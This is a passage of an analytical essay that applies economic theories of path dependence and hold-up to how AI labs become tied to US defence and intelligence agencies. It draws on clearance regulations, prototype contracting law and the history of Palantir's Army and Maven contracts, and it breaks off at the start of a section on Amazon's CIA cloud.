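# Path dependence in how AI labs become entangled with national security agencies

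## Path dependence, and how a company enters classified work

Path dependence is a process in which early steps change the advantages and disadvantages of later ones, so the order of events affects the outcome. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why industries sometimes settle on one technical standard and keep it. Political scientists later used it to explain why institutions last.

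Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Four of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have signed agreements with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Relationships like these tend to start with something modest, such as a pilot contract, a few employees with security clearances, a secure room or an exchange of staff. If each step makes the next one easier to take and harder to refuse, a lab may have much less freedom to say no in a war or other emergency than it had when it signed its first contract. But labs may also deepen these relationships simply because they want the money, or because the government would have pressed them anyway. In that case, the early steps explain little, and turning down a pilot contract would not protect a lab's independence.

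### How early steps can decide later ones

The best-known example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) asked why keyboards still begin with the letters QWERTY. Christopher Sholes, the Milwaukee printer who designed the layout, arranged the keys to stop the metal typebars of an early machine from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, only about 5,000 such machines existed in the United States. Rival designs without typebars soon appeared, so the reason for the layout was disappearing as the industry adopted it.

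David attributes QWERTY's success to touch typing, which teachers in the late 1880s happened to build around Remington's QWERTY machines. Because typists needed keyboards that matched their training, each new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and each new machine made QWERTY more worth learning. Makers could switch layouts cheaply but trained typists could not, so makers adopted QWERTY. By the mid-1890s the standard had reached lock-in, where leaving an arrangement costs more than staying, even if another would have been better from the start.

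The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) turned this kind of story into a model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. If cars arrived all at once on an island where drivers had no preference for left or right, people would at first drive on both sides. Then one side would get slightly ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and everyone would switch to it. Nobody could predict which side would win, the winning side need not be the better one, and small inducements to individual drivers would not reverse the result.

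The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example of the tipping point in a survey of the field. Half the buyers start out preferring technology A, which gives them a payoff of 10 against 8 for technology B, and the other half have the opposite preference. Every ten earlier purchases of a technology add one point to its payoff. Once A leads by more than 20 purchases, even the buyers who prefer B do better with A, so everyone buys A from then on. Chance decides which buyers arrive first, and therefore which technology takes over. Arthur's later paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily shift an economy off such a path.

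The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, distinguishes two senses of path dependence. In the loose sense, earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything. In the strict sense, each step makes another in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. Only the strict sense bears on whether a lab can still refuse national security work. If a company takes a military contract and withdraws after its staff revolt, that is path dependence only in the loose sense, because the first step moved the company away from military work.

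Pierson illustrates the strict sense of path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is two in three. A second red raises the chance to three in four, and a third raises it to four in five.

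The long-run mix is unpredictable at the start. After two draws the urn may hold three red balls and one black, two of each, or one red and three black, each with probability one third. After eight draws there are nine possible mixes, again all equally likely. But the first few draws strongly affect the outcome. If the first ball is red, the odds are three to one that red will hold the majority in the long run, and after three reds in a row they are fifteen to one. Later draws matter much less. The first red ball raises red's share of the urn from 50% to 67%, but once the urn holds 50 red and 50 black, one more red ball raises it only to about 50.5%. If each drawn ball were returned without adding another, the odds of drawing red would never change and the early results would average out.

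The simple urn settles on a stable mix and usually keeps both colours. David, citing a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues, explains that one colour takes over completely only when the advantage of being ahead grows without limit. So path dependence need not end in monopoly or total commitment. A lab could settle into a fixed, moderate share of government work.

Pierson takes four sources of self-reinforcement from Arthur's work on technology and argues that they operate in politics too.

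- Set-up costs. A lab that has paid for a secure building spreads the cost over every further contract.
- Learning. Engineers who have worked out how one agency's analysts do their jobs will serve the next office faster.
- Coordination. Once other contractors write software that assumes a certain model, that model becomes more useful to everyone connected to it.
- Expectations. Officials and suppliers plan around the company they think will still be there in five years, which helps to keep it there.

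Organisations are also hard to change because their members share information channels and codes, which David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared to durable capital equipment. An office that has developed these with one supplier cannot carry them over to another.

### The case against

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis object that most persistence is not a costly error. They distinguish three kinds of path dependence that the literature tends to treat as one. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice binds people without harming them, as when someone parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life. In the second-degree kind, a choice looks bad in hindsight, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third-degree kind, people stay on a worse path even though a better one was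 known and within reach. Only the third kind conflicts with ordinary economics, and they think it is rare because anyone who sees the better path can make money by leading others onto it.

In one of Arthur's examples, technology A gives its first user a payoff of 10 and technology B gives only 4, but after ninety adoptions A gives 19 and B gives 31. Arthur concluded that each newcomer would choose A and everyone would end up worse off. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the owner of B could sell it at a loss to the first users and recover the money later.

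They also have a case in which an early lead did not last. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. The rival VHS format arrived in the summer of 1977 with longer tapes and was outselling Betamax within months. Even the keyboard story is weaker than it looked. Puffert reports that the experiments David cited for a superior layout were dubious, and later ergonomic studies put that layout's advantage at between two and six percent at most.

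David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, defended path dependence by rejecting the three-way classification as misleading for policy. Puffert points out that the disputed cases usually involve people who could not foresee the payoffs, so no owner was in a position to correct the outcome. Pierson adds that the market remedies hardly exist in politics, because nobody can patent an institution, politicians have short horizons, and the rules generally favour whatever is already in place.

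Much of this argument does not apply to AI labs, because the concern is the company's freedom to refuse later demands, not efficiency. Each contract might be profitable for the company and useful to the government, which would make the sequence first-degree and harmless by the critics' standard, yet the company could still end up with much less of that freedom. Puffert makes a related complaint that the classification leaves out who wins and who loses. The critics' point about foresight does apply, because a lab's managers can foresee some of the later demands. If they foresaw them and signed anyway, they made a decision, and calling it drift would understate their responsibility.

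### Hold-up

A supplier can lose bargaining power through a single investment, without a long series of small steps. In what economists call hold-up, one side demands new terms after the other has spent money on something that is worth little elsewhere. *Asset Specificity and Holdups* (Klein, 2009) uses the example of Fisher Body, which built plants to supply car bodies to General Motors. The plants were worth more inside the relationship than outside it, because Fisher could not switch them to another car maker immediately and without cost. The partner can try to extract the difference between the two values.

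In a hypothetical case, an agency offers a lab $70 million to run its model on a classified network. The lab must first spend $40 million adapting the model and building secure premises, then $20 million running the service, so it expects a profit of $10 million. If the deal collapsed after the first $40 million had been spent, the lab could recover $10 million by putting the premises and software to other uses.

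Suppose the agency asks for an extra contract term that the lab dislikes and that would cost it money through lost customers and departing staff. Before spending anything, the lab will walk away if that cost is above $10 million. After it has spent the $40 million, staying brings in $50 million ($70 million less $20 million of running costs) and leaving brings in $10 million. The lab will now accept a term that costs it up to $40 million, even if its opinion of the term hasn't changed.

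The supplier can also hold up the agency. An agency that has retrained its analysts and rebuilt its software around one model would lose that work by switching, and the supplier can use this to raise the price or insist on limits on how the model is used. But the two sides are not equally placed, because a government has legal powers that a car company lacks. Pierson lists the use of political authority to widen existing differences in power as one reason to expect path dependence in politics.

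### What would count as evidence

Two questions help to decide whether a company's history fits the theory. The first is whether its initial step into classified work was small or accidental. A firm that set out from the beginning to sell to intelligence agencies did not slide into the work, and its later contracts need no special explanation. The second is whether that step changed the payoff of the next one, for instance by paying for a facility or by producing an official willing to vouch for the company. Growth alone is weak evidence of this, since a rising defence budget would lift every supplier's sales.

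Path dependence predicts that companies that start differently will end up with different relationships to national security agencies. If labs that once refused military work and labs that sought it arrive at the same terms, a common pull, such as money or government pressure, is the likelier cause. Path dependence also predicts that a company will find it harder to leave as time passes. This prediction is the hardest to test, because a company that never tries to leave gives no evidence of how hard leaving would be. Cases in which a company left, or a government forced it out, are therefore more informative than many cases of steady growth.

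### Getting cleared

The rules for classified work are a good place to look for rising costs, because the US government publishes them. They are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) on eCFR, the government website that keeps federal regulations up to date. Five agencies enforce the manual, including the Pentagon, which does much of the work through its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).

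A company needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that it may hold classified information, before it or its staff can see any. This is separate from an individual's clearance. A company cannot apply for a facility clearance on its own. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, either the government office that wants the work done or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it. Sponsorship can come as early as the bidding stage if the company needs classified material to bid. A firm with no government customer and no cleared partner therefore cannot get a clearance, and established contractors have some influence over who joins them.

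*Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide by Ashley Jones on a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 application packages a year and sends back 67% of them as incomplete. The agency publishes no processing time. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months.

The company must also exist under US law, have premises in the United States, show a record of honest dealing and employ enough cleared people to run its security. It may not use its facility clearance for promotion, though it may advertise jobs that need a clearance.

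Once one of the enforcing agencies has cleared a company, the other agencies covered by the regulations in eCFR will not normally repeat the process. A person's clearance can also carry over to a new employer if the investigation behind it was sufficiently thorough and is still current. Working with a second agency therefore takes less effort than working with the first, and hiring an engineer who already has a clearance saves the company a wait. The effort of getting cleared is a set-up cost in Pierson's sense, and on this point the regulations fit his theory well.

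### Managers, directors and foreign money

Three company officials must hold personal clearances at the same level as the facility's: the senior management official, the security officer, and the person who runs the insider threat programme. eCFR's *Procedures* makes the senior manager personally accountable for the facility and bars them from delegating that accountability. The manager must also stay fully informed about the classified operations and consider classified threat reports when making decisions.

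The government may require other people with influence over the company, such as directors and large shareholders, to get security clearances, or it may let the company formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution stating that the person will have no access to classified information and holds no position from which they could harm the company's performance of its classified contracts. If a lab's directors are responsible for restraining it on safety grounds, an excluded director will not know the details of the classified work, and the board will have put on record that this director cannot disrupt it.

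The government then looks at foreign ownership, control or influence. The company fills in a standard form, and officials weigh the nationality and size of foreign holdings, the company's foreign debts and contracts, and the record of the foreign governments involved. The remedies get stricter as foreign influence grows. In an example from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a British national owns 10% of the voting stock and cannot appoint a director, so a board resolution may be enough. If the foreign investor is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company, the company may need at least one cleared American outside director. If the investor does control the company, the government can require a special agreement that limits the investor's role, or have cleared US citizens vote the investor's shares.

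These arrangements continue after the company gets its clearance. Under the eCFR's text, a company with such a board-level agreement must set up a permanent security committee of directors, meet with the government about the agreement at least once a year and file an annual report. Any cleared company must notify the government when it starts negotiating a merger or takeover with a foreign buyer. The remedies can include reducing income from abroad. For a lab that raises capital around the world, the clearance affects who can invest and on what terms.

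On 7 May 2026 the Pentagon proposed a rule that would extend similar checks to unclassified work, as SmallGovCon's *Proposed Updates to DFARS Regarding Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* describes. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the rule would cover unclassified contracts above $5 million and give a contractor 90 days after the award to adopt any remedies the Pentagon identifies. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), says a review could be triggered by foreign executives, investors with significant governance rights, or material contracts with foreign parties. Under such a rule, a lab would face these checks at the pilot stage, long before it asked for a clearance.

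### Rooms, networks and silence

A company with a facility clearance still needs separate government approval to store classified material on its premises, and officials inspect, sometimes without notice. Depending on the material, the eCFR provides for approved safes, vaults built to a federal standard, and "closed areas" for things too large or awkward to lock in a safe. Some intelligence material needs a stricter kind of room, the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). A company can reuse such a room for other classified contracts, but it is a poor investment for a company that gives up classified work because, in Klein's terms, much of its value exists only inside the relationship with the government.

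Cloud computing has a similar scale. The Pentagon assigns each cloud service an Impact Level (IL), which sets how sensitive the data on it may be. IL2 is for public and other low-risk information. IL4 and IL5 are for unclassified data that the government still controls, with IL5 for the more sensitive part. IL6 is for classified data up to Secret, and Top Secret data needs still more protection. A lab that wants its service to handle data at a higher level has to go through approval and engineering work again. It can save much of that effort by running its model on a cloud whose owner already has the approval, but it then depends on a second company, with government business of its own to protect, to serve its customer.

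Employees come under restrictions as well. Before they see anything classified, the company briefs them on the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for disclosure, and each signs a nondisclosure agreement with the US government, not the employer. The duty not to disclose continues after they leave the job. An employee who refuses to sign gets no access, and the company must report the refusal.

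An employee may share classified information only with a person who has a clearance, has signed the same kind of agreement and needs the information for their work. If a lab sets its own rules for how customers use its models, a cleared engineer may learn from classified material that a military unit is breaking them. The engineer cannot tell an uncleared colleague who writes the rules, an uncleared director or a journalist. Clearing a few policy staff would help only if the government accepted that they needed the information.

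Cleared companies also take on monitoring and reporting duties. They must run a programme that gathers signs of insider threats, train cleared staff every year to notice them, and cooperate with federal investigators. Under the eCFR, that cooperation includes handing over relevant personnel files and arranging private interviews with employees.

The rules do not make it difficult for a company to leave classified work. A company may ask the government to end its clearance, and it must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. Nothing in the eCFR text obliges a cleared company to accept another contract. Returning is harder, because a company that has given up its clearance needs a sponsor again to get a new one, and its staff may need fresh approval. The pressure on a lab to stay must therefore come mostly from the prospect of lost revenue and idle buildings, and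 from customers and employees who have come to depend on the work.

### From prototype to production

The Pentagon often buys new technology through prototype agreements, which are contracts for trying something out that are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. It used them with frontier labs in the deals it announced in July 2025. The law behind these agreements lets the Pentagon follow a successful trial with a full production contract without holding a new competition.

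An older text of the statute on Wifcon, a reference site for government contracting, lists two conditions: the Pentagon must have chosen the participants competitively, and they must have completed the prototype successfully. A rival that didn't compete for the prototype, or competed and lost, may never get a chance to bid on the larger contract.

Congress has since removed the requirement that the original request for proposals warn bidders that production might follow. A final rule from the Department of Defense (2023) implemented the change, so the Pentagon can now award the production contract even if the request never mentioned one. However, a clause in the procurement regulations, *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts*, still calls for evidence that the original solicitation and agreement provided for follow-on work.

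The current statute, published on GovInfo, adds two checks for production contracts that the Pentagon expects to cost more than $100 million, including options. A senior official must find in writing that the earlier prototype project met the legal requirements, and the defence committees in Congress must receive notice, but neither step reopens the competition.

This procedure resembles the urn more closely than any other a lab goes through when entering classified work. A competition for a small trial, held before anyone knows which model will turn out best, can decide who receives a much larger contract later. The resemblance is limited because the statute allows the Pentagon to skip a second competition but does not require it to. Officials who dislike how a trial went, or who want several suppliers, can still open the contract to everyone.

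## Palantir: from CIA-backed start-up to an Army-wide agreement

Palantir Technologies sells software that combines an organisation's scattered data so that staff can search, analyse and act on it. The company does not build frontier models, but its products connect other companies' models to customers' data. It has worked with American security agencies since the 2000s, so its history shows what can follow pilots and prototypes like those that frontier labs began much more recently.

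### A start-up that wanted intelligence work

Palantir was founded in 2003 and began by building counterterrorism software for US intelligence agencies, according to its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020). Commercial customers came later. An early Palantir brochure also describes the product as a tool for the intelligence community "from its inception". Starting with intelligence agencies was unusual in Silicon Valley at the time. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that two of the founders, Peter Thiel and Alex Karp, have criticised other technology companies for neglecting national defence.

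Palantir's early backer was In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment fund that the CIA set up in 1999 to bring Silicon Valley technology to the intelligence agencies. German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, reports that the fund receives about $100 million of public money a year. Its technical staff vet companies closely and, after investing, introduce each company's engineers to potential users in government. The fund's main goal is "pilots and adoptions", its term for government trials that lead to permanent use. Private investors often follow its lead, and In-Q-Tel has said that each dollar it invests usually attracts about $40 from commercial funds.

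In-Q-Tel put about $2 million into Palantir in an early funding round, according to the Bulletin. Truthdig's *How the Government Outsourced Intelligence to Silicon Valley* reports second-hand that in 2005, before the fund invested, Palantir had no customers and no investor except Thiel. In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016), Judge Horn quotes the company as saying that it first developed Gotham, its original product, between 2004 and 2009 with the fund's investment and in partnership with it. Palantir began marketing Gotham in 2009, according to the Federal Circuit's 2018 ruling on the appeal. It therefore spent about five years shaping the product, with help from a fund whose job was to connect it with intelligence users, before selling it widely. Access to those users was probably worth more to Palantir than the $2 million.

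In 2003 In-Q-Tel also backed Keyhole, a mapping company. In-Q-Tel says that within weeks a Pentagon mapping agency was using Keyhole's technology to support American troops in Iraq. Google then bought Keyhole and in 2005 released a commercial version of its product as Google Earth. Keyhole and Palantir had the same backer in the same period, and both had military or intelligence users in mind, but Keyhole's technology became a consumer product while Palantir became a defence contractor. In-Q-Tel has helped to launch more than 800 companies, so its support alone cannot explain Palantir's later size.

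The founders' intentions explain more. Palantir's first step into intelligence work was small but deliberate, because the company wanted these agencies as customers before it had any customers. Karp later made this preference a public commitment in the 2020 prospectus, where he wrote that Palantir had "chosen sides" and would stand by its partners even when that was inconvenient. He also argued that software engineers have no special knowledge of "how society should be organized or what justice requires", and so should not settle how governments use technology. The company does say it turns down some work on ethical grounds, but a company with these views has less to lose from a deep relationship with the government than a lab that wants to set its own limits on military use.

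### The Army builds its own system

By the mid-2010s, Palantir's customers included the Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In a 2015 submission to the Army, Palantir reported 25 deployments covering every major Marine Corps command, with more than 15,000 accounts at peak use. It also said it already had some deployments within the Army.

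The Army, however, was building its own system, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A). It was the Army's main tool for processing and sharing intelligence, and it combined commercial, government and open-source programs. Palantir alleged in court that the Army had spent about $6 billion on the system over 15 years. The Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, wrote in December 2015 that the first version was fully operational but its data architecture was more than ten years old and close to obsolete.

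Meanwhile, military personnel in the field were asking for Palantir by name, and the court record includes three of their formal requests for its platform. In one, from February 2015, the requesters described the platform as proven, reported that several units already had it, and concluded that it met all of their organisation's needs. Use in one unit was creating demand in others, even though Army headquarters had no plan to buy the product for everyone.

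The Army's studies also supported buying commercial software. In July 2014 MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, recommended that the Army start the second version of DCGS-A with a commercial cloud service and data platform, then add what was missing. In July 2015 the Army's systems analysts compared commercial software, government-owned software and a mixture of the two, and rated the mixture highest.

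In the same month, an Army market research report reached the opposite conclusion. It stated that the Army could not buy the new version as a commercial product because three features were unavailable on the market, but gave no supporting analysis. It also classed Palantir's answer to an earlier inquiry as "non-responsive". Horn notes that, of the 43 companies that replied to that inquiry, only Palantir received this label.

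Shyu then approved a plan to give the whole job to a single contractor, on the grounds that the tasks were too closely connected to split between companies and that competition for each one would interrupt development and raise the price. This was a lock-in argument, made before the Army had chosen a contractor. Palantir also argued from lock-in, but against the plan, warning that it would "lock the Army into an irrelevant and unusable 'flagship' intelligence architecture" for a decade.

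### Palantir sues the Army

The Army asked for bids on 23 December 2015. Palantir protested to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that hears complaints about federal contracts, and lost in May 2016. On 30 June 2016 it sued in the Court of Federal Claims. The next day, more than six months after asking for bids, the Army issued a formal finding that no commercial product could do the job.

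The case depended on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, a 1994 law that favours commercial products. Before asking for bids, an agency must research the market and use that research to determine whether a commercial product meets its needs, could meet them if modified, or could meet them if the agency made reasonable changes to those needs.

On 3 November 2016 Horn ruled that the Army had skipped this determination and barred it from awarding the contract until it complied with the law. The Federal Circuit upheld the decision on 7 September 2018. It acknowledged that agencies have wide discretion over what they buy and that the law does not require them to write down their conclusions about commercial products. But the Army knew that Palantir's product might be suitable and had ruled out commercial products with almost no explanation.

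The ruling only obliged the Army to consider commercial products properly before rejecting them. An agency that did so could still lawfully build its own system instead of buying from Palantir or another company.

The case fits poorly with a strong version of path dependence. The Army changed course even though it had spent $6 billion on its own approach, by Palantir's estimate, and had committed staff, contractors and a worldwide system to it. This fits the argument of Liebowitz and Margolis that anyone who sees a better path can profit by leading others onto it. But Palantir needed more than a better deal to offer. It also needed a statute, two court rulings and the money to pursue a case for more than two years.

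### The Army becomes a customer

In March 2018, before the appeal court had ruled, the Army reconsidered commercial products and chose Palantir and Raytheon, a traditional defence contractor, to compete for orders worth up to $876 million over ten years (C4ISRNET, 2018). There were eight bids, according to the Pentagon's notice, which is reproduced in ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7 Million and Above*.

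A year later the Army picked Palantir over Raytheon to deploy the system. According to industry experts cited by the Los Angeles Times (2019), this was the first time a Silicon Valley software company had led a program of record, a military programme with its own line in the long-term budget. The next phase was worth up to $823 million. Six companies bid, and the Army chose Palantir and BAE Systems to compete for orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir, BAE Share $823M Contract Award with Army*.

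These sums are ceilings, and the government can pay far less. Federal Compass' *Army Award*, a page on a site that tracks federal contracts, shows $45.9 million in obligations (money the government has committed) for Palantir's share of the 2018 contract, about 5% of the $876 million ceiling. The contract was still valuable to Palantir because it made the company an established Army supplier.

In March 2024 the Army awarded Palantir $178.4 million to build ten prototypes of TITAN, a ground station that handles intelligence for targeting (Nesaw 2024, *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype*). The award was the third phase of a prototype agreement. The Army also extended the agreement for its data platform, Army Vantage, by 12 months to December 2024. According to the contract notice in Defense Daily, this was the 21st modification to the agreement,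 which has a ceiling of $115 million.

### Maven Smart System

Palantir's largest military product grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. Google left the programme in 2018. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

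The programme produced software called Maven Smart System. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map, and AI models mark possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all without changing programs. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using the system with data from 179 sources.

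There is some evidence that Maven works well. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, which found that about 20 people using Maven could match an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, so the comparison probably overstates Maven's advantage. But even a tenth of that gain would give commanders a good reason to keep Maven, apart from switching costs.

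The main contract dates from 29 May 2024, when the Department of Defense's *Contracts For May. 29, 2024* (2024) listed a five-year award to Palantir of up to $480 million for the "Maven Smart System prototype", with one bid solicited and one received. The 2018 Army contract, for a different product, had drawn eight bids. Chowdhry (2024), in *Palantir Wins $480 Million Army Contract For Maven AI Technology*, reported a first order of $153 million, covering the Joint Staff and several combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region or field.

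Palantir also received a $33 million prototype agreement to bring other companies' software into what Chowdhry describes as a "government-owned, Palantir-operated data environment". The government has the legal rights to it, but a rival that wants to reach Maven's users has to fit its product into a system that Palantir runs, which makes that system more useful.

The Pentagon soon signed a separate $99.8 million contract for Maven user licences, running to September 2029, according to a notice in Defense Daily. Maher (2025) reported in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* that the Pentagon added $795 million to the original contract in May 2025. This modification kept the end date but raised the ceiling to $1.275 billion, more than two and a half times the original figure, in just under a year. HigherGov, another contract-tracking site, shows about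 $329 million in obligations, again well below the ceiling.

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that Maven become a program of record, which would make it a permanent part of the budget. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), he argued in his memo that this would provide stable funding. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the Army would manage all Maven contracts and that the change was due before the end of September. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

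The war with Iran strengthened Maven's position. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. In May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress that the question was no longer whether such warfare worked but how to extend it to more than three million users (Stanley, 2026). By September every combatant command was using Maven, and the Pentagon was adding logistics, supply chain and budget data to it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). But some sources questioned the effort's early results, according to Vincent's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*.

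### The Army-wide agreement

On 31 July 2025 the Army replaced 75 contracts involving Palantir with a single agreement. Fifteen were prime contracts, which the government signs directly with a company, and the other 60 were related contracts. The U.S. Army (2025) announced that the agreement would run for up to ten years, that other parts of the Pentagon could also use it, and that purchases could not exceed $10 billion. The Army stressed that it had not committed to spending any particular amount.

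The 75 contracts show how far Palantir had already spread through the Army, office by office. Merging them probably saves the Army money by removing reseller fees and reducing paperwork. It also means that the next office that needs data software can order Palantir's products through an existing agreement, while a competitor may need a new contract. The agreement includes volume discounts too, so each purchase can make later ones cheaper. This resembles Arthur's model of rising payoffs, except that the Army and Palantir wrote the effect into a contract.

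Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) reports that the deal came four months after the Army cancelled plans for another $10 billion software purchase. The two were not direct substitutes, since the cancelled purchase was for modern software development and the Palantir deal was for licences to finished products. The Army said in its announcement that it was still committed to strong competition.

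In 2015 the Army wanted one contractor to build its data system, but ten years later it had a broad agreement with one company, Palantir, which sells such systems ready-made. Palantir's lawsuit was about whether the Army should build or buy, so the ruling did nothing to stop the Army from becoming dependent on a commercial supplier.

### What made each step easier

Palantir is known for its forward-deployed engineers, who work inside the customer's organisation and adapt the product there. Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, describes embedding with users as the way the company finds out what to build. It also describes a sales strategy in which engineers tackle a customer's most pressing problem first, win trust, and then extend the software to more divisions and users. What these engineers learn in one unit makes the next one quicker to set up, as Pierson's account of learning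 predicts.

Palantir tells investors in its annual report that high installation costs, the risk of failure and long sales cycles "raise the barriers to entry for competition". According to its 2020 prospectus, setting up a new customer took 14 days on average in the second quarter of that year, less than a fifth of the time it had taken a year earlier. Faster installation makes it cheaper for an office to start using Palantir, but does not reduce the cost of stopping.

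Palantir's products also change the form of the customer's data by turning rows in separate databases into linked objects such as people, events and places. An analyst tracking roadside bombs, for instance, might connect one explosion to a vehicle, a phone number and an informant's report. Other staff can then build applications on top of those links. Palantir claims in its prospectus that every additional user, developer, system and application makes the product more valuable to all the others in the organisation. It had reason to exaggerate this effect because it was about to sell shares, but the Marine Corps provides a practical example. The Corps has ordered its units to use a new reporting app that DefenseScoop describes as housed inside Maven. To leave Maven, the Corps would have to move or replace that app as well.

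Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 by 2026, but the estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. These users are like the trained typists in David's account of the QWERTY keyboard. When they move to another unit, they bring their skills with them, which gives the new unit a reason to choose the same software.

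The legal precedent from Palantir's 2016 lawsuit, by contrast, made the company's next sale easier without making it harder for the Army to choose another supplier. Any company with a commercial product can rely on it, including Palantir's competitors and the frontier labs. In its prospectus, Palantir credits the lawsuit with making it possible to become the "default operating system" for data across the US government. The law professor Steven Schooner wrote after the appeal that the decision seemed to revive a long-standing duty to research the market, though the title of his paper, *Commercial Products and Services*, leaves open whether it was "Much Ado About Nothing".

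Palantir has benefited from newer purchasing routes of this kind. In fiscal year 2025 it won $27 million, or 40% of the Pentagon's unclassified spending through a simplified procedure for innovative commercial technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). Congress and the Pentagon intended the procedure partly to attract new suppliers.

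Palantir's sales to private companies offer a rough way to judge how much of its growth came from these effects, because those sales involve no clearances, prototype agreements or programs of record. Revenue was $742.6 million in 2019, and Government Technology's *Palantir Reveals Business Details Before Going Public* puts the government share at 47%. In 2025 revenue was $4.5 billion and the government share was 54%. Government revenue rose from about $350 million to about $2.4 billion, roughly sevenfold, while commercial revenue rose from about $390 million to about $2.1 billion, roughly fivefold. Private companies also face switching costs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of lock-in from that of a popular product. It does suggest that most of the growth can be explained without the particular ways governments buy.

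### Could a customer leave?

Palantir responds to worries about dependence by saying that the data belongs to the customer. It states in its filings that it does not collect, mine or sell data, and that its software works on data the customer already has. In its 2020 prospectus, it adds that the software connects a customer's existing systems without displacing them, so the customer can keep its earlier investments.

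An agency that owns its data can still find it hard to leave Palantir. It would still have its original reports and images in its own systems, but it would also want the links its analysts had drawn between them, the rules about who may see what, and the applications staff had built. Those are useful only if the agency can extract them in a form another program can read, and even then someone would have to rebuild the applications and retrain the users. This switching cost grows with every year of use.

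The promise to leave existing systems in place has also weakened as Palantir has succeeded. Defense One quotes Stanley as saying in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems that the military once used to analyse data. An agency that has retired its old tools cannot fall back on them. Stanley also said that the Pentagon prefers to license the software and leave development to the company rather than own it. That spares the Pentagon the cost of maintaining the software but leaves it with less to build on if the relationship ends.

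Palantir reported in 2020 that its twenty largest customers had been with it for an average of 6.6 years. This is weak evidence that customers cannot leave, because a company's biggest customers are usually the ones that stayed and expanded, and the figure leaves out customers who stopped using the software.

Under its contracts, the Pentagon could stop buying from Palantir quite easily. The Army agreement sets a maximum but no minimum, and the government has committed only about a quarter of the ceiling on the main Maven contract. Palantir gets more than half its revenue from governments and would suffer badly if orders stopped. But the Pentagon would face operational difficulties, because it would have to move every combatant command to another system while continuing to plan and fight.

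The Army's departure from its own system is the best-documented exit in this history. In October 2014, Shyu proposed ending development of the first version early, and the Army chose Palantir's system to replace it in March 2019, almost four and a half years later. Replacing Maven would be a larger job, because it now serves all the armed services and other suppliers' tools run inside it. When the Pentagon ordered its contractors in 2026 to remove Anthropic's Claude, the model behind Maven's language tools, it kept Maven and began replacing the model.

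## Amazon and the cloud built for the CIA

Palantir sells software, but an agency can run software on secret data only if the computers are approved to hold that data. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's division that rents out computing power, has supplied such computers to American intelligence agencies since 2014. For several years no other cloud company could offer as much. The government held more large competitions during and after that period, and their results give a fair idea of how much a head start in classified work helps.

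### A copy of Amazon's cloud inside the CIA

In June 2012 the CIA asked for bids on a contract called Commercial Cloud Services, or C2S. Judge Wheeler (2013), in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, describes it as a request for a "custom clone" of a company's public cloud, the data centres whose machines any customer can rent. The Government Accountability Office, which later heard a complaint about the contract, gives the terms in *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013). The winner would install the copy on government premises and run it for all the intelligence agencies. An agency could rent bare machines and run its own systems, or have the company manage everything except the agency's programs and data. The cloud also had to add and remove machines automatically as demand changed. The CIA allowed 270 days to get it working and set a ceiling of $600 million.

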